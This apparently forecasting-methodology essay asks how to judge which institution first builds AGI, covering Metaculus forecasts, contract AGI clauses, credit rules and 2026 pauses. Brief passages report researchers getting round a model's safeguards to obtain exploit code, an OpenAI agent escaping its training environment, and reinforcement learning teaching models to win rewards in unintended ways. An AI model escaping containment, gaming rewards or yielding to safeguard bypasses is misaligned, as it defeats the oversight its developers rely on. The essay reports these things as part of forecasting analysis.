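Metaculus also has an easier question, about a "weakly general" system. In July 2026 its forecasters' median date was September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI, so the stricter tests added a little over three years. In October 2025 the gap was more than five and a half years, according to the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which Anthony posted in 2020. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the date for general AI came forward by more than two and a half years, while the date for weakly general AI moved by only about six weeks.

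Even the easier tests leave room for dispute. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a February 2026 post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing a weak Turing test, GPT-3 with passing a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and GPT-4 with passing the SAT, a college admissions exam. Only a classic Atari game remained. But these are three different models, so their combined successes don't show that any one system could pass all three tests.

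Expert surveys show larger differences. In one, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues list the time it takes to deploy machines and the framing of the survey's questions as reasons for the gap. They say different framings of a single definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. A survey from the year before had medians of 2060 and 2164, a gap 35 years larger.

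A Forecasting Research Institute panel, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, uses a stricter definition of AGI than most. According to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the system must outperform top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The panel's median in spring 2026 was 2050, about 20 years later than the Metaculus date for general AI. Some of that difference must come from the definition, but the two groups consist of different people, so nobody can say how much.

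The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI or giving any conditions for judging the prediction. According to Lee, the report's policy is to judge a prediction on all of its conditions, and it scored its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

These gaps affect who is likely to win as well as when. The winner will almost certainly be an existing laboratory if the target is a year or two away, but that is much less certain if it is 24 years away. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not exist 24 years ago, in 2002.

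### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

A great deal of money once depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Their partnership began in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, those rights would end when OpenAI's board declared that it had. If so, OpenAI's directors would have been deciding a question in which their own organisation had a financial interest.

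The companies later tried a financial definition. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The reported condition is less precise than it looks. An accountant can check how much profit a company has made, but the condition concerned the ability to make it, which has to be forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a fairly ordinary chatbot, or build a brilliant system and lose money on it in a price war.

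In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end, and Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have through 2030. But less depended on the verdict than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

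An independent panel was an improvement on a board judging its own company, but the announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they were to apply. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, and OpenAI had reason to declare early because it would stop paying Microsoft once the panel agreed. The process also didn't address who was first, since the provisions would not have applied if Anthropic had built AGI before OpenAI.

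A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but two months later they were gone. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison takes the quoted phrase as the end of the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. The immediate reason for the new talks was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this could breach their contract.

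The two companies needed to know when the payments would stop, and a date and a cap determine that without defining AGI. Someone forecasting who will build AGI first can't avoid defining it so easily. Still, the contract's history suggests appointing a judge who has nothing to gain from the outcome and giving that judge a written test.

### Whether Amazon's investment depended on AGI

Amazon's investment in OpenAI raised the same issue. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding $35 billion "when certain conditions are met." The Information reported that the conditions could include OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

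Amazon's regulatory filings confirm only part of this. GeekWire reports that Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and would have to buy them if there was a public listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon redacted. According to the copy of the filing on Boardroom Alpha, the parties' obligations would end if Amazon had not invested the full amount by December 31, 2028.

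Altman told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden event was not AGI. But the remark only rules out new deals that AGI would end, as it would have ended parts of Microsoft's. It is compatible with a deal in which AGI triggers a payment.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had still not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had met neither of two conditions, a public listing and a major AI breakthrough, and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft.

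Amazon has already invested the money in OpenAI, so the investment doesn't now depend on AGI. The contract may have included an AGI milestone, but the public record is inconclusive. Amazon was free to pay early, so the completed payment is not evidence that OpenAI has built AGI.

### Claims and achievements

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI has arrived. A forecaster can't name a winner from that statement without knowing which system Huang had in mind, who built it, when, and what test it had passed. Nvidia also sells chips to many of the candidates and benefits from confidence in AI whichever of them is ahead. Huang may be right under some definition of AGI, but his statement can't resolve a question that uses a different definition.

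Forecasting questions about claims are much easier to resolve than questions about achievements. Metaculus's question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No, as did a question on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. But a laboratory could have built AGI in 2025 and kept quiet to avoid alarming regulators or alerting competitors, and a Yes would have shown only that a laboratory was willing to make the claim.

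How far a claim should move a forecaster depends on how often laboratories would make it falsely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has met the success condition. It would announce this 80% of the time if it had, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. After an announcement, the probability that it has succeeded is:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31, or 31%.

If the laboratory also has to let outsiders test the system, it will make fewer false claims. If the chance of a false claim falls from 20% to 2%, an announcement raises the probability that the laboratory has succeeded to about 82%.

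### Arriving first, winning the market and staying ahead

First arrival means being the first institution to meet the success condition, which doesn't guarantee the most customers or profit. In July 2026 ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, so OpenAI could sell a new kind of system widely even if a rival had built one months earlier. A company can also succeed commercially without building the system. Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI, has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and supplies both with its own AI chips.

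A lasting lead is another, separate criterion. Sarma and colleagues describe how xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between November 17 and December 11, 2025, and each briefly took top positions on benchmarks before the next one overtook it. Forecasters asked who was ahead on those two dates could have given different answers and both been right.

Much of the concern about who reaches AGI first is about who will control what comes after. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months, with a range from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. A laboratory that reached weak AGI six months before its rivals could lose its lead well before those 28 months had passed. For someone worried about superintelligence, the more relevant question is who will build it first, and who reaches AGI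 first is one piece of evidence about that.

### A model success condition

The following condition is for a general system that does the kind of work people do at a computer. Its numbers are debatable, but any usable condition needs rules on the same points.

1. **Tasks.** A panel selects five tasks from each of 40 occupations, using a list of occupations published in advance. It keeps the 200 tasks secret until the test.
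2. **Level.** Reviewers compare the system's work with that of experienced professionals, without knowing which is which. An attempt succeeds if the work is at least as good as the median professional's.
3. **Reliability and autonomy.** The system makes ten fresh attempts at each task, from one written instruction and with no human help. It passes the task if at least nine attempts succeed.
4. **Breadth.** A single system must pass at least 180 of the 200 tasks, including at least three in every occupation.
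5. **Cost.** Running the system may cost no more than five times what a professional would charge for the same work.
6. **Judges.** The panel has five members, named before forecasting begins, who have no financial interest in any candidate. They decide by majority. Unreleased systems count, but only if the panel has tested them.
7. **Date.** The arrival date is the earliest date on which secure records show that the version that passed was complete.
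8. **Ties.** Any institution whose arrival date falls within 30 days of the earliest one shares first place, and each receives an equal share of the credit when the forecast is scored.
9. **Late discovery.** The result stays provisional for two years. If another institution produces a preserved copy of an earlier system and records of its date, the panel tests it and corrects the result if it passes. After two years the result is final.
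10. **Safety.** The panel separately names the first institution whose qualifying system has also completed 10,000 tasks under outside supervision without a serious incident, such as breaking into another organisation's computers.
11. **Deadline.** If no system has met the condition by December 31, 2035, the answer is "nobody".

The ten attempts stop a developer from winning with one lucky demonstration. A system that succeeds on one attempt in five would pass a given task about four times in a million. The rule is worse at separating stronger systems, because one that succeeds on 80% of attempts would still pass a given task only about 38% of the time. More attempts would help, but the panel's reviewers already have 2,000 pieces of work to judge for each system.

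A late discovery can overturn a tie. Suppose Lab A's system passes in March 2031, and records date its arrival to February 10. Lab B's system passes in April with an arrival date of March 1, 19 days later, so the two labs share first place. In 2032, Lab C hands over a preserved internal model with secure records from October 2030. If that model passes, Lab C becomes the sole winner, even though the public first heard of its system more than a year after the others. Under the Metaculus rule, which counts from the first public description, Lab C would have stayed behind both labs.

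A rule of this kind cannot credit a project whose developers refuse to have it tested. A military laboratory might build a qualifying system in 2029, never show it to the panel, and lose to a company that builds one two years later. The rule therefore identifies the first qualifying system that outsiders can verify, so a forecaster who uses it should give secretive institutions a lower probability than their technical ability alone would justify.

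## Listing the institutions and deciding who gets the credit

After defining a success condition, the forecaster can list the institutions that might meet it first. The list must cover every possible outcome, and its answers must not overlap, so that exactly one comes true and the probabilities add up to 100%.

Besides the named institutions, a question with a deadline needs the answer "nobody by then". It also needs a residual option, usually called "other", for institutions that the forecaster didn't name or that don't exist yet.

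Ties are plausible, so they need a rule too. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns the limits of calculating with only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Anthropic's result was somewhat stronger, but neither that nor the order of release shows which laboratory had a proof first. If a list counts a tie as a full win for both laboratories, its probabilities can add up to more than 100%. The model success condition avoids this by splitting the credit equally.

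### Two attempts at a complete list

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to list every active project to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, most of them at universities and companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 across 37 countries.

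For the second survey, the researchers started from the 2017 list and read three more years of the field's journal and conference proceedings. They also used older surveys, Google and Google Scholar. They added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up on readers' suggestions. They relied entirely on published information and searched mainly in English.

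A project qualified if it was working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence and had shown some public activity between 2018 and 2020, even if it had since shut down. The researchers left out deep-learning groups that did not explicitly say they were trying to build AGI, because so many groups were using deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

They recorded seven attributes of each project.

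| Attribute | The 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Type of institution | 39 at least partly in private companies, 15 in universities, 3 in governments |
| Open-source code | 33 published some code, and 5 more supplied it on request |
| Military connections | 9 had identifiable connections |
| Nationality | 32 led from the United States, 5 from China, 4 from the UK |
| Stated goals | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit (some had several) |
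| Engagement on safety | 18 had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue, 4 dismissed it, 38 unclear |
| Size | 53 had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, 4 had roughly 50 or more |

The second survey also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so Baum had missed 25 of them, or 36%. Six of these had no public presence in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that about six projects might be invisible in 2020 for the same reason. But nearly all the projects Baum missed were small, and the four largest were already on the 2017 list. Missing a third of the projects may affect a forecast of who will be first much less than missing a single large project would.

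The four largest institutions in 2020 were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both led from Lausanne, began as attempts to simulate a brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 along with its European Union funding, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023, and OpenAI restructured in 2025. A forecaster who went by size alone in 2020 could not have distinguished DeepMind and OpenAI, which became leading candidates, from the two that closed.

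Many smaller projects did not last either. Twelve of the 45 projects from 2017 were inactive by 2020. Microsoft had bought and dissolved Maluuba, a Montreal company. SNePS, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, had stopped when its leaders retired, and a project at Singapore's defence research agency had stopped when its leader left. The 2020 list included Uber AI Labs because it had been active within the previous three years, although Uber had announced its closure in May 2020. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Vicarious, one of the larger projects on the list, in 2022.

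The 72 names do not include Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, or xAI, which was founded in 2023 according to Cybernews' *“Super intelligence” fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI* (2026). Even a complete list in 2020 would therefore have missed two of today's four best-known candidates.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also considered Google Brain for the survey but left it out because it focused on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. In 2017, before the survey, its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A forecaster who lists only institutions that say they want to build AGI will leave out some that have the means to build it.

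### How large to make "other"

The residual option covers existing projects that the forecaster left out, secret projects, and institutions that don't exist yet. Only the last of these depends heavily on the date. A company founded next year is unlikely to beat everyone to a system that arrives in 18 months, but it could easily be first to one that arrives in 15 years. The forecaster can therefore estimate the newcomers' share period by period:

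P(newcomer is first) = sum over periods of P(arrival in period) × P(newcomer is first | arrival in period)

Suppose the forecaster assumes that somebody will build the target system eventually, and uses these invented numbers:

| Arrival | Probability | Chance that a newcomer is first |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 50% | 3% |
| In 3 to 10 years | 30% | 25% |
| After 10 years | 20% | 50% |

The newcomers' total is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.19, or 19%. If omitted and secret projects have a 5% chance in every period, "other" should get 24% overall, but only 8% in a forecast that assumes the system arrives within three years. The right figure for "other" therefore depends on the period the forecast covers.

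The 2020 list is a rough check on the middle row. Six years later, two of the four best-known candidates are newcomers, so 25% does not look too high. But four laboratories are a tiny sample, and training a leading model costs far more now than in 2020. On the other hand, a newcomer can rent computers instead of buying them. The Straits Times' *Musk calls Tesla-SpaceX merger a ‘good idea’ as SpaceX posts first profit* reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting data centres to developers such as Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI.

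Former employees of OpenAI, which was already on the list, founded Anthropic, and Musk had helped found OpenAI before he started xAI. A forecaster guessing what "other" contains might do better to watch who is leaving the leading laboratories than to search for unknown companies.

Dividing the residual option into parts makes it easier to examine. A play-money market on Manifold, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, has separate answers for another specific company, for a government or coalition of governments, and for universities, independent researchers and non-profits. In an old snapshot, traders gave these 10%, 9% and 0.7%, or about 20% in total. (Some market contracts omit "other" altogether.)

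The same market has no "nobody" option. If no one has built human-level AGI by 2030, it pays out on whoever has made the most progress. Its prices therefore mix the chance of building AGI first with the chance of only being ahead at the deadline.

### What counts as one institution

The market also lists "OpenAI/Microsoft" as a single answer. This spared traders from dividing the credit between the partners, but it makes the price hard to use because it combines bets on OpenAI with bets on Microsoft winning with its own system. The pairing is also out of date, since Amazon's stake in OpenAI now gives Amazon some claim to be included.

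The market's rules for mergers and collaborations give the credit to whoever clearly leads the core research. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers then led the work, Anthropic would win. If no one clearly leads, the credit goes to whichever partner is higher on the list of answers. A joint project of OpenAI and Google with no clear leader would count for OpenAI/Microsoft because that answer is at the top of the list.

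Another Manifold market, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, had a rule that the buyer wins after a takeover, so if Meta had bought Anthropic, it would have been credited with Anthropic's success. If two listed companies merged, the market would have split the result between them in proportion to their valuations. This split is easy to calculate, but a valuation reflects a company's whole business. A laboratory worth $200 billion that merged with a phone maker worth $800 billion would get a fifth of the credit for a system its own staff had built.

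Whether a list should credit the researchers or the owner depends on who will use it. Someone choosing a job mostly wants to know where the best research happens, while a regulator needs to know who can decide to release the system or switch it off. Crediting the researchers gives a different answer from crediting the owner in most of the cases that the list needs a rule for.

| Case | Credit follows the research team | Credit follows control |
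|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent |
| Partnership | The partner that leads the research | The partner that decides on release |
| Merger | The original laboratory whose staff lead the work | The merged company |
| Spin-out | The new company | The new company, unless its parent keeps control |
| Government takeover | The laboratory, if its staff carry on | The government |
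| Consortium | The member that leads the research, or all members jointly | The body that governs the consortium |
| Key team leaves | The team's new employer, if the team finishes the system there | The new employer, if it controls the finished system |

A forecast can become outdated within days if a team leaves. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered him a job, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him. One commenter on the 2025 market, who would have named OpenAI "hands down" a week earlier, now thought Microsoft was the obvious leader. Altman soon returned to OpenAI. If the staff had left, a forecast naming only "OpenAI" would have been about a company without most of the people who had made it a favourite.

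The name "xAI" is out of date. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and later folded it in as SpaceXAI (Asianet Newsable, *SpaceX Bundles Grok, X, And Cursor Into New Subscription Tiers*). In October Musk renamed it SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a switch to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Tesla, Musk's car company, had invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before the sale, so its shareholders acquired an interest in a SpaceX subsidiary (Fortune, 2026). Tesla and SpaceX may also merge. Tesla's chair said on December 3 that talks had progressed but the companies had not reached agreement (*Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*, 2026).

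The Manifold market that pairs OpenAI with Microsoft covers all of this, because its answer is "xAI or another Elon Musk-led AI initiative". The 2025 market listed xAI but not SpaceX, and its merger rules covered only companies on its list. If it had still been open in February 2026, its rules would not have determined whether to credit a later success to xAI or to "other". A forecaster can avoid the problem by naming each candidate together with its successors and deciding in advance whether "successor" means the company that owns the laboratory or the one that employs its researchers.

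### Credit along a chain of suppliers

One company may train a model, a second may build a system around it, and a third may decide what the system works on. On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that the company developed and ran on its own infrastructure, using copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed the proof on the third day of the run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

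The result is that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a long random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer reads of the string than an ordinary computer needs. The argument starts from an older theorem that the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" after T reads is a polynomial in the string's bits, of degree at most 2T. PSI's system proved that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one by reading one influential bit after another until the remaining bits hardly matter.

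Three rules for assigning the credit are defensible. Under the first, credit goes to whoever trained the model, which here is Anthropic. Training a leading model is the most expensive step and the hardest for a newcomer to replace, and the same model might have found the proof inside another company's system. This rule suits someone who wants to know which laboratory has the strongest underlying technology.

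If credit goes to whoever built the complete system, PSI wins. The argument for this rule is that a success condition applies to a working system, and a model alone may not meet it. How fair the rule is to Anthropic depends on how much PSI's system added to Anthropic's model. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, does not know how much it added. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he was surprised that OpenAI had not included a proof in a large batch of results a few weeks earlier, which may suggest that a strong model alone was not enough. This is weak evidence, since he did not know whether OpenAI had tried, and its models are not Anthropic's. A better test would give the same Anthropic model the same problem and budget without PSI's system.

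The third rule credits whoever directed the work. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that PSI's David Turturean led the project, built the system, set it the problem and checked the results. Aaronson names Jim Halverson, a professor who advises PSI, as the other leader. PSI therefore gets the credit again, but only because it both built and directed the system. If a university had rented the system and chosen the problem, the university would have gotten the credit.

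Directing an AI system may also become a weaker basis for credit as systems need less direction. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that, according to the project's public files, AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean code. Turturean revised the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. Choosing a good problem and answering for the result are real contributions, but a person can make them without being able to build anything like the system that did the rest.

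On his blog, Aaronson congratulated Turturean, Halverson, PSI and Claude, but a forecasting question about who will build advanced AI needs a single rule for assigning credit. A reasonable rule is to test the model in a simple, standard setup and credit its trainer if it meets the success condition there. If the model meets the condition only inside another company's system, that company gets the credit.

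A company that builds on someone else's model also depends on getting access to it. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Turturean used Fable 5.2 through early access and that PSI kept the result private until Anthropic was close to releasing the model. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Anthropic trains the first model good enough to be the core of a target system, a 50% chance that it then gives a startup early access, and a 10% chance that a startup with access completes a qualifying system before Anthropic or anyone else. The startup's chance of being first by this route is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. Under a rule that credits the trainer, that 2% would count toward Anthropic's chance instead.

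### States and open-weight models

States belong on the list, but their entries need careful wording. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they noted that a serious military programme might well be classified. The nine projects with military connections mostly did basic research. A government that pays a company to do the work differs from one that runs its own laboratory. In the Manifold market, only government-led work counts towards the government answer. A takeover that left a company's staff in place would be hard to classify under that rule.

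Countries should not appear on the same list as institutions. If "China" and "DeepSeek" are both possible answers, a success by DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, would make both correct. Someone who wants to compare countries should make a separate forecast by adding up the chances of each country's companies, universities and state projects.

Chinese laboratories should be on any list for general AI. The 2020 survey is a poor guide to them because it relied mainly on English-language searches and excluded most deep-learning groups. It examined Alibaba and found no AGI project there, and it predates DeepSeek. Both companies now release open-weight models, meaning they publish the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who downloads these weights can run the model and train it further, and the developer can't withdraw access afterwards.

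This makes credit harder to assign. Suppose a startup downloads a Chinese laboratory's model, trains it further, builds a research system around it and meets the success condition. It would be odd to call the startup the first to build advanced AI if it only added an interface, or to give the laboratory all the credit if the startup spent a year and a billion dollars on further training. The judges can use the test proposed for PSI's case, and they don't need anyone's permission to run it. They put the original weights into the standard setup and see whether the model passes. If it does, the laboratory was first, and the arrival date is the day it finished the weights. Otherwise, the startup gets the credit.

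Open weights are also a reason to assign more probability to "other". When a strong model is free to download, a newcomer can compete without training its own, and the last improvement might come from a group that no forecaster has heard of. How much more probability to assign depends on the credit rule. If the credit always goes to whoever trained the model, a group that succeeds by changing only the surrounding system adds nothing to the newcomers' share.

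## Stating what is assumed about pauses, laws and secrecy

Besides the target, the success condition and the list of institutions, a forecaster has to state what they assume will happen to those institutions while they work. A government can order a laboratory to withdraw a model, a laboratory can stop training for its own reasons, and several laboratories can agree on a limit. A comparison that ignores these possibilities is implicitly a forecast for business as usual.

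This invented forecast for the end of 2030 shows how much the assumption can matter.

| Scenario | Probability of scenario | Lab A first | Lab B first | Another institution first | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No major interruption | 60% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| A government restricts Lab A for a year | 15% | 10% | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| A common limit slows every laboratory | 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
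| All scenarios together | 100% | 25% | 27% | 18% | 30% |

Lab A is the most likely to succeed if nothing interrupts the work, but Lab B is slightly more likely once the other scenarios are included. The most likely single outcome is that nobody succeeds in time. Lab A's 35% without interruptions and its 25% across all scenarios are both legitimate forecasts, as long as the forecaster says which one they are giving.

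The forecast has to include "nobody by the date" as a possible answer because a pause that applies to every laboratory lowers all their probabilities at once. Without that answer, the forecaster has to divide its 30% among the institutions. Lab B's probability then rises from 27% to 39%, which is only its probability of being first given that somebody succeeds by 2030.

"Business as usual" has also become hard to define. It could mean that nobody interrupts the laboratories from now on, or that interruptions continue as often as in 2026, when there were several.

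### The interruptions of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyberdefence partners. Three days later the US government put export controls on both, barring foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

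The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security and the danger that hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, mostly its own older ones, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

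Losing customers for 19 days is unlikely to decide who builds advanced AI. A longer order could, especially if it applied to the laboratory's own researchers. Bove notes that the ban would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a laboratory that uses its best model to build the next one would lose more from that than from a few weeks of lost sales. It is also hard to predict which laboratory a government will restrict. If Anthropic's tests are right, many models shared the reported weakness, so capability alone didn't determine which laboratory was restricted. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) warned against leaving access to government discretion, "especially if the winners are chosen before the rules are clear."

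OpenAI has also delayed its own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In September, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. OpenAI described the competitive setback as real but has not published how large it was.

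In the autumn, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post concedes that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic also disclosed it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A forecaster can reasonably believe in the delay without trusting its exact length, which matters because a six-week delay would use up most of a two-month lead.

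The kind of law Anthropic wants would probably not change the ranking of American laboratories much, since all of them would wait. It would help any foreign developer that was close behind.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to forecast. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. The article cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees want future frontier models kept for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

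The sources are anonymous, and neither company has announced that it will stop releasing its best models. But a partial version of the practice already exists. Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased system called Model 2 in August, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If internal-only use became normal, a success condition that requires public release would make "nobody" much more likely. A condition that counts unreleased systems would still allow a winner, though perhaps one that outsiders could name only years later. A forecast should therefore say whether it assumes that the laboratories disclose what they have. (How much an internal model reveals about its maker's chances is a matter for the evidence.)

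### The proposal for agreed limits

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

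Altman and Brockman's preferred measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it about a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's newest models below 0.8.

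Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, so it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as programming.

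The difference is large, judging by the figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. On the perplexity scale, where lower is better, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.902 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.876, so GPT-4.5 was the better predictor of text. On Anthropic's internal capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A perplexity limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

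The choice of measure could therefore change which laboratory is first, even if the same limit applied to all of them. A laboratory that excels at reinforcement learning could keep improving its models under a perplexity limit, while one that depends on better pretraining would have to wait. Kaplan also expects laboratories to learn to game the measure. He expects a limit on pretraining alone to push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to earn rewards in unintended ways. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, outside auditors inside the laboratories, and a delay before a laboratory uses a frontier model to develop its successor.

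Perplexity is difficult to compare across laboratories. OpenAI's test data come from its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that laboratories train on different mixtures of data and divide text into pieces differently. By December 5 the two companies had exchanged figures and criticisms but had not agreed on a limit. A forecaster who gives a common limit some probability should also say what that limit would measure.

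### The White House accord and Gan's model of a race

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment with internal controls, have a team check those controls, use an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

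In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) used a mathematical model to ask whether such an accord would slow a race. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

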